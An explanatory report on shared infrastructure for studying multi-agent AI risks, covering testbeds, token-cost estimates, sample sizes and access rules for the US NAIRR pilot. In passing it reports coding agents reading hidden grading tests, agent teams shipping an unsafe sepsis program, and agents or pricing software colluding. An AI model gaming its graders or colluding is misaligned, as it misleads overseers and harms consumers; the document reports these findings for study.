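# Research infrastructure for AI safety: public computing, shared test environments and the network of AI safety institutes in the study of multi-agent risks

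## What is research infrastructure for AI safety, and why would multi-agent risks need it?

Research infrastructure for AI safety is the computing, models, test environments, records and institutions that many research groups share to study how AI systems might cause harm. Such sharing is common in other sciences. Astronomers share telescopes and physicists share particle accelerators because very few universities could pay for either alone. Shared infrastructure is newer and less complete in AI, and much of the equipment belongs to the companies whose products the researchers want to examine.

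Studying multi-agent risks puts particular strain on research infrastructure. An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps, uses tools and carries out tasks with limited human direction, for instance by writing and running code. Two or more agents that interact, communicate or share an environment form a multi-agent system. A multi-agent risk is a possible harm that arises from their interaction and may not appear when a tester examines each agent alone. To study such a risk, a researcher has to run the whole group, which costs more than running one agent and may require agents from competing companies.

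### The parts of the infrastructure

Computing is the most familiar part of research infrastructure. A national computing resource is a public programme that gives researchers time on machines they could not otherwise afford. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), for example, connects researchers to computing, data, models and training. Researchers apply for an allocation of computing time or of credits for using a model.

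Computing time is of little use without a model to run. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. For most leading commercial models, the developer keeps the parameters and sells access over a network, so it decides who may use which version and for how long.

Researchers also need environments in which to run agents. A testbed is a reusable environment for running and measuring agents under set conditions, and a sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems. A constant concern with testbeds is external validity, the degree to which their results hold in real use. Poor construction can also spoil results. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, studied teams of coding agents on small programming tasks and found that the agents had been reading the hidden tests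 that would grade their work. When the two researchers repeated the key conditions with decoy files in place of the tests, the agents still looked for the tests in four fifths of 244 runs.

Records let other researchers reuse a finished experiment. The fullest kind of record is a transcript, which contains an agent's messages, its tool calls and, where available, its written reasoning. Destefanis and Aste released data on all 1,902 runs of their main study, so another group can use them to study new questions without paying to repeat the runs.

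Institutions supply the staff who maintain this infrastructure. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks; some now use other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Several institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members sometimes hold joint testing exercises, in which several of them design and run a test on the same models.

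Agent infrastructure is different from research infrastructure, despite the similar name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term for technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that shape how deployed agents interact with each other and with the world. Its three functions are to attribute actions to particular agents or their users, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm. The term covers identifiers for agents, communication protocols and tools for undoing an agent's actions, but not cloud computing or memory systems, which an agent needs just to operate. They compare agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which change the road, as opposed to training programmes for drivers. Research infrastructure would then be the test track and the archive of accident reports. The two kinds can support each other, since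 a system for reporting incidents with deployed agents would also give researchers data, but someone can fund either without the other. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise lists better multi-agent evaluations and agent infrastructure as separate measures.

### How groups of agents fail

Several 2026 papers take their categories from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by 44 authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. It sorts the remaining failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

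Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite having the same goal. To illustrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but when the two copies shared a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind, they blocked its path in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies without the special training did so in 2 of 40.

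They use "conflict" for any case in which agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without making the others worse off. Their example is GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a lake of fish, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. In that 2024 study, even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

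Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and a study by Assad and colleagues found that after adoption, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. No one needed to instruct the software to collude, because an algorithm that adjusts prices to earn more can learn that a price war lowers its profits.

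Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. The petrol case comes from a real market, though the pricing software was much simpler than today's agents. The other two come from simulations with language models that are now several generations old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as AI systems get better at communicating. It was still occurring in August 2026. In one of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each owned one step of an eight-step calculation. The team failed in all ten runs because the agents never settled whether to round at every step or once at the end, though they discussed it every time. There is similar evidence from *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs and small groups of coding agents, where success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

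Behind the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors, which can combine and which they do not claim to be complete:

- information asymmetries: one agent knows what another does not, and may gain by hiding it;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with undesirable traits;
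- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops, as trading programs did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010;
- commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats;
- emergent agency: the group has goals or capabilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security: interaction opens new routes of attack, for instance when several agents split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps.

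One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, thought multi-agent systems were "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. That may well be right. If it is, researchers would still need to test groups of agents, but laboratories that study AI-assisted hacking or fraud would need to run those tests routinely instead of leaving them to a specialist field.

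### Safe alone, unsafe in a team

The need for this infrastructure rests on the empirical claim that testing agents individually does not show how they will behave as a group. The best evidence so far comes from Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave agents the records of 400 intensive-care patients and asked for a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

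No program can meet both the safety target and the cost target. The test set holds 100 patients, of whom 28 have sepsis, so a program that catches 95% of cases must treat at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 and discharging the other 73 costs $144,500, an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore have to sacrifice some safety or spend more money, and the experiment measures which they do.

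In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager split the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower when the team wrote it than when the single agent did. The drop was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other four models dropped between 12 and 17. So neither a good result from a single agent nor a good result from a team on another task predicted how well a team would do.

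Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder looked after its own module, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to repair it. Across the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. This result calls for some caution because another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to each run's final score. The explanation also fitted the recommender task less well. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and provide every agent with a written safety specification. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

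An earlier study by a largely overlapping team, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern on 12 tasks with older models, two of them from OpenAI. The team concluded that "alignment does not compose by default", where alignment means that a model keeps to its developer's published rules of conduct. In their simulated consultancy, when one agent refused to work on a dubious proposal, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The researchers limited their claim to the existence of realistic cases of this kind, and did not say that every model or every team shows the gap.

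### What governments could do

In the governance section of their report (4.2), Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments and other public and private bodies support research on multi-agent risks by funding it, offering prizes and bug bounties, or building infrastructure for it. They cite two examples of infrastructure, the 2023 report of the task force that planned the NAIRR and Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI publishes. The infrastructure proposal is only a clause with these two citations, and it doesn't estimate cost or scale. The report followed preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of the body that became UK AISI, so the idea did not come entirely from outside the institutes.

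Agents from different developers will interact in the real world, so the developers may need to test them together, but each may be unwilling to expose commercially sensitive systems to a rival. Hammond and colleagues think governments could help coordinate this, possibly through AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. For instance, an institute might receive two companies' agents under confidentiality, run them against each other and report the results without giving either company the other's system. Hammond and colleagues also want records that no single company keeps, such as "ecosystem graphs" that document which products depend on which models and datasets.

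### The argument for public provision

Hammond and colleagues see many multi-agent risks as collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from a solution but each party gains by leaving the work to others. They conclude that private actors will do too little about these risks unless they agree on common rules. They also expect companies to "undersupply" some agent infrastructure, such as tools for monitoring and for reporting incidents. They do not say the same of research, so extending the argument to it takes a further step.

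When an agent from one company negotiates with an agent from another, neither company controls or sees the whole exchange. The sponsor pays for a study of such exchanges, but the findings help every company whose agents take part. Suppose a study costs $10 million and would save each of ten developers $3 million. Together they would save $30 million, but any one of them that paid for the study alone would lose $7 million. In general, a study that costs *c* is worth doing for the group when the combined benefits *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ exceed *c*, but developer *i* will pay for it alone only if its own benefit *b*ᵢ exceeds *c*.

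An industry consortium could close that gap by sharing the cost, but it would still have little reason to count losses that fall on people outside the industry. German petrol stations that used the software profited from higher margins, which motorists paid for. A public body can count the motorists' losses, which is the better argument for public funding over a consortium.

Private developers already do some of this research, since they run large numbers of agents together and have their own reasons to study them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that distinctive risks arise even when one organisation governs all the agents, and a developer that sells teams of agents will lose customers if the teams do bad work. In the sum above, the developer's own benefit may exceed the whole cost. Anthropic researchers co-wrote both of the studies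 of teams described earlier, and the second came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme. The researchers also published their code, including magelab, the software that ran the teams in the later study.

However, their published work has a predictable gap. Srinivasan and colleagues built every team from copies of one Anthropic model and gave its members a shared goal. They explain that they used only Claude models because the software for running them as agents was the easiest to use. Shen and colleagues included OpenAI models, but they also ran each team on a single model and studied only cooperation. Neither study could have produced a cartel or conflict between agents that serve different owners.

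That gap is likely to persist because sellers have less reason to fix some multi-agent problems than others. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that miscoordination can be fixed technically, for example with common standards, whereas conflict and collusion follow from what the agents stand to gain. The paper's use of "inevitably" in its account of misaligned behaviour seems too strong, but the distinction helps explain who would pay for a fix. Miscoordination makes the product worse, so the seller wants it fixed. An agent that colludes on prices, however, may serve its buyer very well. Fear of regulators and bad publicity still gives the seller some reason to prevent collusion, though a weaker and less regular one than customer complaints.

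The case for public provision is therefore much stronger for interactions between agents with different owners than for teams of agents inside one company. For agents with different owners, it justifies some public effort but does not settle what form that effort should take. Grants to universities might be enough for small experiments like those of Destefanis and Aste at University College London, who ran teams of up to 16 agents on a commercial coding product. Liability rules, which Hammond and colleagues also discuss, could give developers a reason to pay for more of the research themselves. A public computing centre would not be enough for the hardest cases, because a government would also need the developers' consent or a law to run two rivals' unreleased agents against each other.

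## What does an experiment on many interacting agents require?

Developers have little commercial reason to look for price-fixing among sales agents with different owners. An experiment on it would need most of what research on interacting agents needs in general. Suppose a university team builds a simulated market to test whether sellers' prices settle above the competitive level. The market has 100 agents, 50 selling and 50 buying, each working for a different owner. Each agent takes 200 turns. On each turn, it reads the market rules, its own recent history and any messages from other agents, then posts a price, makes an offer or sends a message.

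The team varies whether agents can write to each other privately, whether a monitor publishes every sale, and which of three mixes of models the agents run on. Those choices make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions. Language models generate text partly at random, so the team repeats each condition ten times, for a total of 120 runs and 2.4 million turns. The team needs funding for those turns, models from several companies, and market software that records events in enough detail to show whether agents formed a cartel or their behavior matched by chance.

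### Five criteria for a testbed

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a research call of up to $10 million, with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency among the partners. The text of the call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes testbeds as the first major bottleneck, because without them researchers can hardly evaluate or compare work on the other topics. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* gives the same five criteria as the call. A testbed should be:

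- scalable: it can hold a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge;
- high-fidelity: its agents behave like frontier agents, which run on the most capable current models, and not like coarse abstractions of them;
- externally valid: researchers can work out in which real conditions its results deserve trust and in which they do not;
- safe and secure: researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without the risk of letting it loose;
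- reproducible: different researchers can compare their methods on it.

The foundation sets no numbers for these criteria, so the market team would have to justify its own. A hundred agents may be enough for a specialist marketplace but far too few for a national one. Reproducibility also needs interpretation when the agents behave partly at random. Another laboratory can't expect the same transcript, but it should see cartels form about as often.

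Even an experiment with high-fidelity agents can lack external validity, meaning that its conclusions may not hold outside the simulation. The team could use the newest commercial models in its simulated market and still learn little about real commerce if the simulation lacks refunds, advertising and customers who give up and leave. To establish external validity, the team would need to compare its results with data from real marketplaces, and the companies that run those marketplaces hold most of that data.

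The criteria also conflict with each other. The foundation points to a trade-off between scale and fidelity, because frontier models are expensive and a fixed budget buys either a few realistic agents or many crude ones. Realism also conflicts with reproducibility. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend testing agents on long tasks in real settings, and had one agent publish an app in Apple's App Store. They accept that nobody can repeat such a test exactly, partly because information on the internet changes from year to year. Realism conflicts with safety too, because a live connection and a real bank account make an agent more like a deployed one but also allow it to do real damage.

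### What the experiment would cost

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and they charge more for what a model writes than for what it reads. If each agent reads 4,000 tokens and writes 500 on every turn, one run takes 80 million tokens of reading and 10 million of writing. The 120 runs take 9.6 billion and 1.2 billion. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, which gives

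9,600 × $4 + 1,200 × $20 = $62,400,

or $520 a run.

If every agent reads the latest message of every other agent, each agent reads 99 × 500 = 49,500 tokens per turn instead of 4,000, and the bill rises to about $499,000. Doubling the number of agents would then double the writing but roughly quadruple the reading. In a large experiment, the budget can therefore depend more on which agents read each other's messages than on the number of agents.

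The choice of model matters even more. The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices to both versions of the experiment, using OpenAI's rates for short prompts.

| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | 4,000 tokens read per turn | Every agent reads every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $156,000 | $1,248,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $124,800 | $998,400 |
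| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $62,400 | $499,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $31,200 | $249,600 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1,560 | $12,480 |

For comparison, the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a notice about the joint call, lists two sizes of award, with maximums of $300,000 and $1 million. Run on Opus 5.5, the cheaper version of the experiment would cost about a fifth of the smaller maximum, and the version in which every agent reads all the others would exceed it.

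These estimates are probably low. Five hundred tokens leave an agent little room to reason before it acts, and at 2,000 tokens a turn the writing alone would cost $96,000 on Opus 5.5. Agents can also spend a lot of money without doing anything useful. The app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $1,000. Developing the app took $25 worth of tokens, and the other 97.5% of the cost went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

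Caching can greatly reduce the bill. The developer stores the processed opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. On Opus 5.5, reusing stored text costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the opening must match exactly and be at least 512 tokens long for this model, and by default it stays stored for five minutes after each use; other requests can reuse it only once the first response has started.

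In the market where all agents read each other's messages, the team could begin every prompt with the same list of all 100 messages and put each agent's own instructions at the end. In each round, the first request would store the 50,000-token list at $5 per million tokens, and the other 99 would reuse it. Reading would then cost about $1.24 per round instead of $19.80, and the whole experiment about $54,000 instead of $499,000, apart from the agents' individual instructions. But this only works if all the agents see the same messages in the same order and act in rounds. The saving would be much smaller with private messages, which half the conditions allow. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests that can wait for batch processing. That suits surveys better than markets, since no agent can take its second turn until the batch with its first turn comes back.

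A team that uses a small open-weight model pays no charge per token but needs machines to run it on. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, used mistral:7b to study how posts spread through networks of 1,000 agents. They ran 100 simulations for each combination of four posts, three networks and 12 starting points, for a total of 14,400. Each decision was a short yes-or-no query, which takes far less computation than a turn in the market, but few university teams could afford that many runs on a frontier model.

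### How many mixes, and how many runs

A real marketplace would contain agents from many developers, and the number of possible mixes grows quickly. With *n* models and groups of *k* agents, the number of different groups, including those with several copies of the same model, is

(*n* + *k* − 1)! / (*k*! (*n* − 1)!).

Ten models make 55 pairs and 220 triples, counting those that include the same model more than once. A market of 100 agents could combine the same ten models in about 4.3 trillion different proportions. No budget would cover testing all of them, so the team has to choose a few mixes and have a reason for each. It might test a market with a single model, a market split evenly among several developers, and a market in which one developer has most of the customers.

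A large number of agents can also make a team overestimate how much evidence it has. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied populations that play a naming game. Pairs of agents meet at random, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Populations almost always agree on one word in the end, but the word can differ between runs. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", about 63% of the runs at the smallest of four population sizes settled on "African" and the rest on "White". Within a run every agent gives the same final answer, so each run counts as one observation, however many agents it includes.

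The same applies to a cartel, which either forms in a run or doesn't. Outcomes for individual agents, such as each seller's profit, contain somewhat more information, but less than one independent observation per agent. If the outcomes of *m* agents in one run have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent observations. With 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine observations. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of conversations among ten agents over 15 turns, accordingly treats each run as one independent observation.

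If a cartel forms with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 26%. A team that sees no cartels in ten runs can therefore rule out only rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 5%, it would need 59 runs in the same condition, all without a cartel, which would cost about $30,700 on Opus 5.5. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 such runs and cost about $155,500.

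Comparisons between conditions have the same problem. Suppose three cartels form in ten runs with private messages and none form in ten runs without them. Even if private messages made no difference, all three cartels would form under the same condition about one time in five. Ten runs are enough only when an effect is very large. For example, the coding team failed all ten attempts at Destefanis and Aste's rounding problem, so by the same calculation it must have had a true failure rate of at least 74%.

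The market team could learn much more from its $62,400 by testing fewer conditions. If it ran only two of its twelve conditions, 60 times each, a result of no cartels would rule out rates above about 5%. The number of repeats it needs also depends on the model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. In one setting, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time, while GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 30.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. A short pilot on each model would show which ones need the extra runs.

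### Rival models, shared clocks and fixed versions

The market needs agents from competing developers because the developer seems to affect how an agent treats others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that in a group made up of copies of one model, an agent that weighs the stakes may produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule. Researchers have to vary the environment systematically to tell the two apart.

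Connecting the models is no longer the hard part. In *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations* (2026), researchers gave seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three Chinese developers the same task and tools in engineering simulation software. They connected the models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools, and reached five of them through a single intermediary. Each model worked alone, so the study doesn't show how the seven would interact. But it suggests that a market team would spend more time on the developers' terms of access than on software.

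A less obvious difficulty is that models respond at different speeds. In a market that runs continuously, a fast model would see and act on new prices first. The team can remove that advantage by making the agents move in rounds, but the experiment then leaves out the effects of speed, which would matter in an actual market too.

The records need a common order of events. If two sellers raise their prices within a second of each other, one may have copied the other, or both may have reacted to a third. If each agent's log uses its own clock and the clocks differ by two seconds, the team could get the order backwards. A sequence number from the market software avoids this. The log also has to include everything each agent read before it acted, because a seller can't have copied a price it never saw. The tools requested in the joint call, which would trace a group failure back to particular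 agents, interactions or chains of delegation, would have little data to use without such a log.

Someone then has to read what the agents write. In the cheaper version, they write 1.2 billion tokens, and having Opus 5.5 read them once would cost $4,800. One reading may not be enough, since Kapoor and colleagues warn that even automated analysis of long transcripts can miss important behaviour. They recommend releasing logs so that other people can examine them.

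Commercial models can change during an experiment. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, asked models whether they would give part of their money to a partner they had no information about. Within days, the rate of giving rose from roughly 60% to 93%, although the model's name stayed the same. The direction of the main effects was more stable, and a bad report about the partner still reduced giving. If the market team ran one condition on Monday and the next on Friday, a shift of that size could be mistaken for an effect of the condition. Running the conditions in random order and recording the exact model version and date of every run both help protect against this.

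Some model names are aliases that will refer to newer models as they come out, including those OpenAI offers for its cybersecurity models. Developers also withdraw old versions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of eight models in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), is no longer available on Anthropic's own service, though two cloud companies still offer it. A laboratory can keep a copy of an open-weight model for as long as it likes, so a small set of open-weight runs gives later researchers something they can repeat.

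### Can small groups predict large ones?

Several results suggest that the outcome of an experiment can change with the size of the group, so running eight agents instead of 100 would avoid much of the cost but might give a different answer. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and populations reversed that preference only once they had six or more members. For each model and pair of words, there was a size above which populations that reached agreement always chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A team that stopped at ten agents would sometimes have the final answer and sometimes be far below the threshold, and it could not tell which from the small groups alone.

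Wu and Xiao found that gossip stopped working as a check on selfish agents when the population grew. Agents could punish a selfish partner by giving less, but only if gossip about the partner reached them. With eight agents, gossip led to ten such punishments. With 64, it did not reach the deciding agent in any of 945 opportunities. In a rule-based version, each victim told only four others, so the share of decisions with relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew a hundredfold. A public record of bad behaviour kept the share of decisions with relevant information near 93%.

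Wu and Xiao turn this into a method of prediction. They estimate a mechanism's effect by multiplying the share of decisions that a piece of information reaches by how much it changes each decision, then adding up the results for every route the information travels. Researchers can often calculate the first quantity from the software and measure the second with cheap single questions. The sum is wrong if they overlook a route or if the routes affect each other, and one of Wu and Xiao's own advance predictions failed. Even so, the market team could use the method to check, before spending anything, whether messages between sellers could still reach enough of them in a market of 100.

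Baumann and Starnini used tests of a single agent to predict the behavior of 1,000, with some success. They told the agent how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a post, then asked whether it would share the post too. The percentage alone did not predict its answer well. An agent almost never shared when two of ten accounts had, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions based on both numbers closely matched the full simulations, including the point at which a post suddenly spread through the network, while predictions that ignored the number of accounts followed did not. However, the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, which made them far easier to predict than sellers who bargain over 200 turns.

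Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, offers a rule for when such shortcuts work. He replaced the language-model households in a simulated economy with simple formulas fitted to a few hundred to a few thousand real model decisions. When every agent reacts to the same public figure, such as the inflation rate, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* as the number of agents *N* grows. When agents react to their neighbours or to private information, averaging them can leave an error that adding agents does not remove. In one test with private information, the error in the formula for whether people work was the same with 3,200 agents as with 100. If the rule carries over to the market, simple substitutes should work better in conditions where everyone follows published sales than in conditions with private messages, where a cartel would be easiest to hide.

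### Can small models stand in for frontier models?

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests using distilled models, which are smaller models trained to copy a larger model's answers, as proxies. *GenWorld* (2026) describes using distillation to simulate more than 200,000 agents in a city. Flint and colleagues did something similar by storing each model's probability of choosing a word for every possible memory and drawing from the stored values. That let them run each experiment 1,000 times, and their checks against live models showed close agreement. The method was practical because their agents had only two words to choose from and a short memory, whereas a seller agent that can write anything to anyone has too many possible situations to list.

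An undistilled small model is a riskier substitute, because the available evidence gives no reliable way to predict a strong model's behaviour from a weak one's. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of ten agents worked on tasks in which they could help each other at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while the more capable o3 achieved 17%. The correlation between capability and performance across all eight models was 0.16, but with so few models that figure is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction and does not show that the two are unrelated. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason often failed to sustain cooperation in games about contributing to a common fund, while traditional models did better. A team that used an older model to save money could therefore see more cooperation than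 it would get from current ones.

Distillation imitates the original model more closely. *APS* (2026) describes a substitute that was trained on 8 million decisions by a full language model and then used to simulate 10 million agents. Moving it to a new model, prompt format or population generally requires collecting new decisions and retraining. The substitute could also miss rare behaviour that the team wants to study. If cartels form in one run out of 50, for example, the training data may contain few or no examples of them.

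None of these studies compares collusion in a group of small models with collusion in a matching group of frontier models. The market team would need that comparison, and could make it by running all 12 conditions on Claude Haiku 5.5, which would cost $1,560, and then repeating a few of them on Opus 5.5. Those few should include at least one condition in which the Haiku agents did not collude, because otherwise the team would miss any cartels that only Opus forms.

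## What computing do public programmes offer researchers?

A public programme could give the market team money or credits to run commercial models, and time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to run open-weight models. All 120 runs on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $62,400. NAIRR, the US programme, provides both kinds of support, though on a far smaller budget than its planners wanted.

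### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $30 million budget line

The US government set up a task force in 2020 to plan NAIRR. According to a bill in the US Congress, the task force's final report is dated 24 January 2023. The task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing and other resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years. The organisation running NAIRR would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year.

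Congress has not funded anything on that scale. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, started a pilot in January 2024 with resources it and its partners already had. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners contribute computing, data, models and software in kind. The pilot served over 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) puts the figure at about 900 by September 2026.

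For the 2026 fiscal year, a Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot and a House committee proposed $25 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and its House counterpart. The final agreement provided $30 million, according to Federal Budget IQ and the University of Colorado. The Task Force's plan averages $433 million a year, about 14 times as much. This comparison understates the pilot's resources, because the $30 million excludes donated credits and the cost of supercomputers that NSF pays for under other headings. But donations are easier to withdraw, and in January 2026 three of the pilot's cloud providers, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud, were "on pause".

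The outlook for 2027 is unclear. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage while cutting the agency's AI spending from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million. The chapter on AI has no separate figure for NAIRR. The request would also cut NSF's discretionary budget by 55%, but Congress may well refuse. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026 after a request for $3.9 billion, and in May 2026 a House committee approved $7 billion for 2027, as AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports. Some members of Congress also want to write NAIRR into law. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from the office of Rep. Obernolte, has separate sections on NAIRR and on testbeds for AI.

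### What the Operations Center will do

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF is paying $35 million over five years. The Operations Center will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, train and support users, and build a single website where researchers can find and request resources. It will also gradually take over work that separate teams do for the pilot.

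NSF's call for proposals ruled out using the award to acquire or run the machines on which researchers do their work, to carry out research, or to hold competitions for new resources. The award averages $7 million a year, about an eighth of the lowest figure the Task Force gave for running NAIRR. NAIRR may therefore be easier for multi-agent researchers to use in 2027 but have no more GPUs.

The Operations Center must also convene a forum of NAIRR users, who will elect their own chair and board. This forum could matter more to that researcher than the website, because researchers could use it to ask for things the programme does not routinely offer, such as several models kept running side by side for a week. NSF will review the Operations Center's performance after 24 months and set new milestones, so early requests have a better chance of shaping them.

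### How to get an allocation

The rules below come from *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a set of slides for applicants (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, January 2026). The Operations Center may change the rules.

Users of an allocation must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Universities and non-profit organisations qualify, and some companies may. Most resources are open to people who are not US citizens. But if the market team had a co-author at a British university, that person could help design the experiment but not log in to run it.

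The team then chooses one of three tracks. A start-up project lasts up to three months, uses one resource, and takes about two weeks to approve. It suits a pilot experiment of about ten runs on one model. A full research project lasts up to 12 months and can combine several resources. The market team would need this track if it wanted OpenAI credits, Anthropic credits and GPU time. The third track, for "deep partnerships", pairs researchers with a company that wants to collaborate on selected topics.

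A full application is a proposal of at most three pages, with references and CVs attached. It covers the scientific goal, the resources requested and how the team calculated them, the support the team needs, and its experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. They judge how well it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the team needs NAIRR for the project, and whether the resource estimate is sound.

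Successful proposals go to a matching committee, which decides where each project will run and may change the amount of computing it receives. If the chosen machine is too busy, the pilot moves the project to other machines as capacity allows, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The team hears the outcome within three months and then waits one to three weeks for accounts. It must report on its progress and make its research products openly available.

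Two of these rules directly affect research into interacting agents. Reviewers want evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale before, but few academic groups have run 100 agents on frontier models. Groups without this experience could use the start-up track, but it covers only one resource, so they could not use it to pilot a market that mixes commercial models from two companies.

The other rule, which concerns independence, gives every organisation that supplies resources a representative on the matching committee. Applicants can ask to be hidden from the private partners only if they request government-funded resources alone. A team that wants OpenAI credits to test whether OpenAI's models fix prices must therefore accept that the company may learn of the study in advance. Dahan and colleagues describe scientific review as a separate, earlier step, so a company's place on the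 committee does not give it a veto over scientific merit. A developer with advance notice could still watch the team's account or adjust its own model, and the team would find this hard to detect.

### What would a typical allocation buy?

NAIRR measures GPU time in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they run. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes three sample requests, two of them marked as excellent. The samples illustrate what reviewers like and are not averages, but they give an idea of scale.

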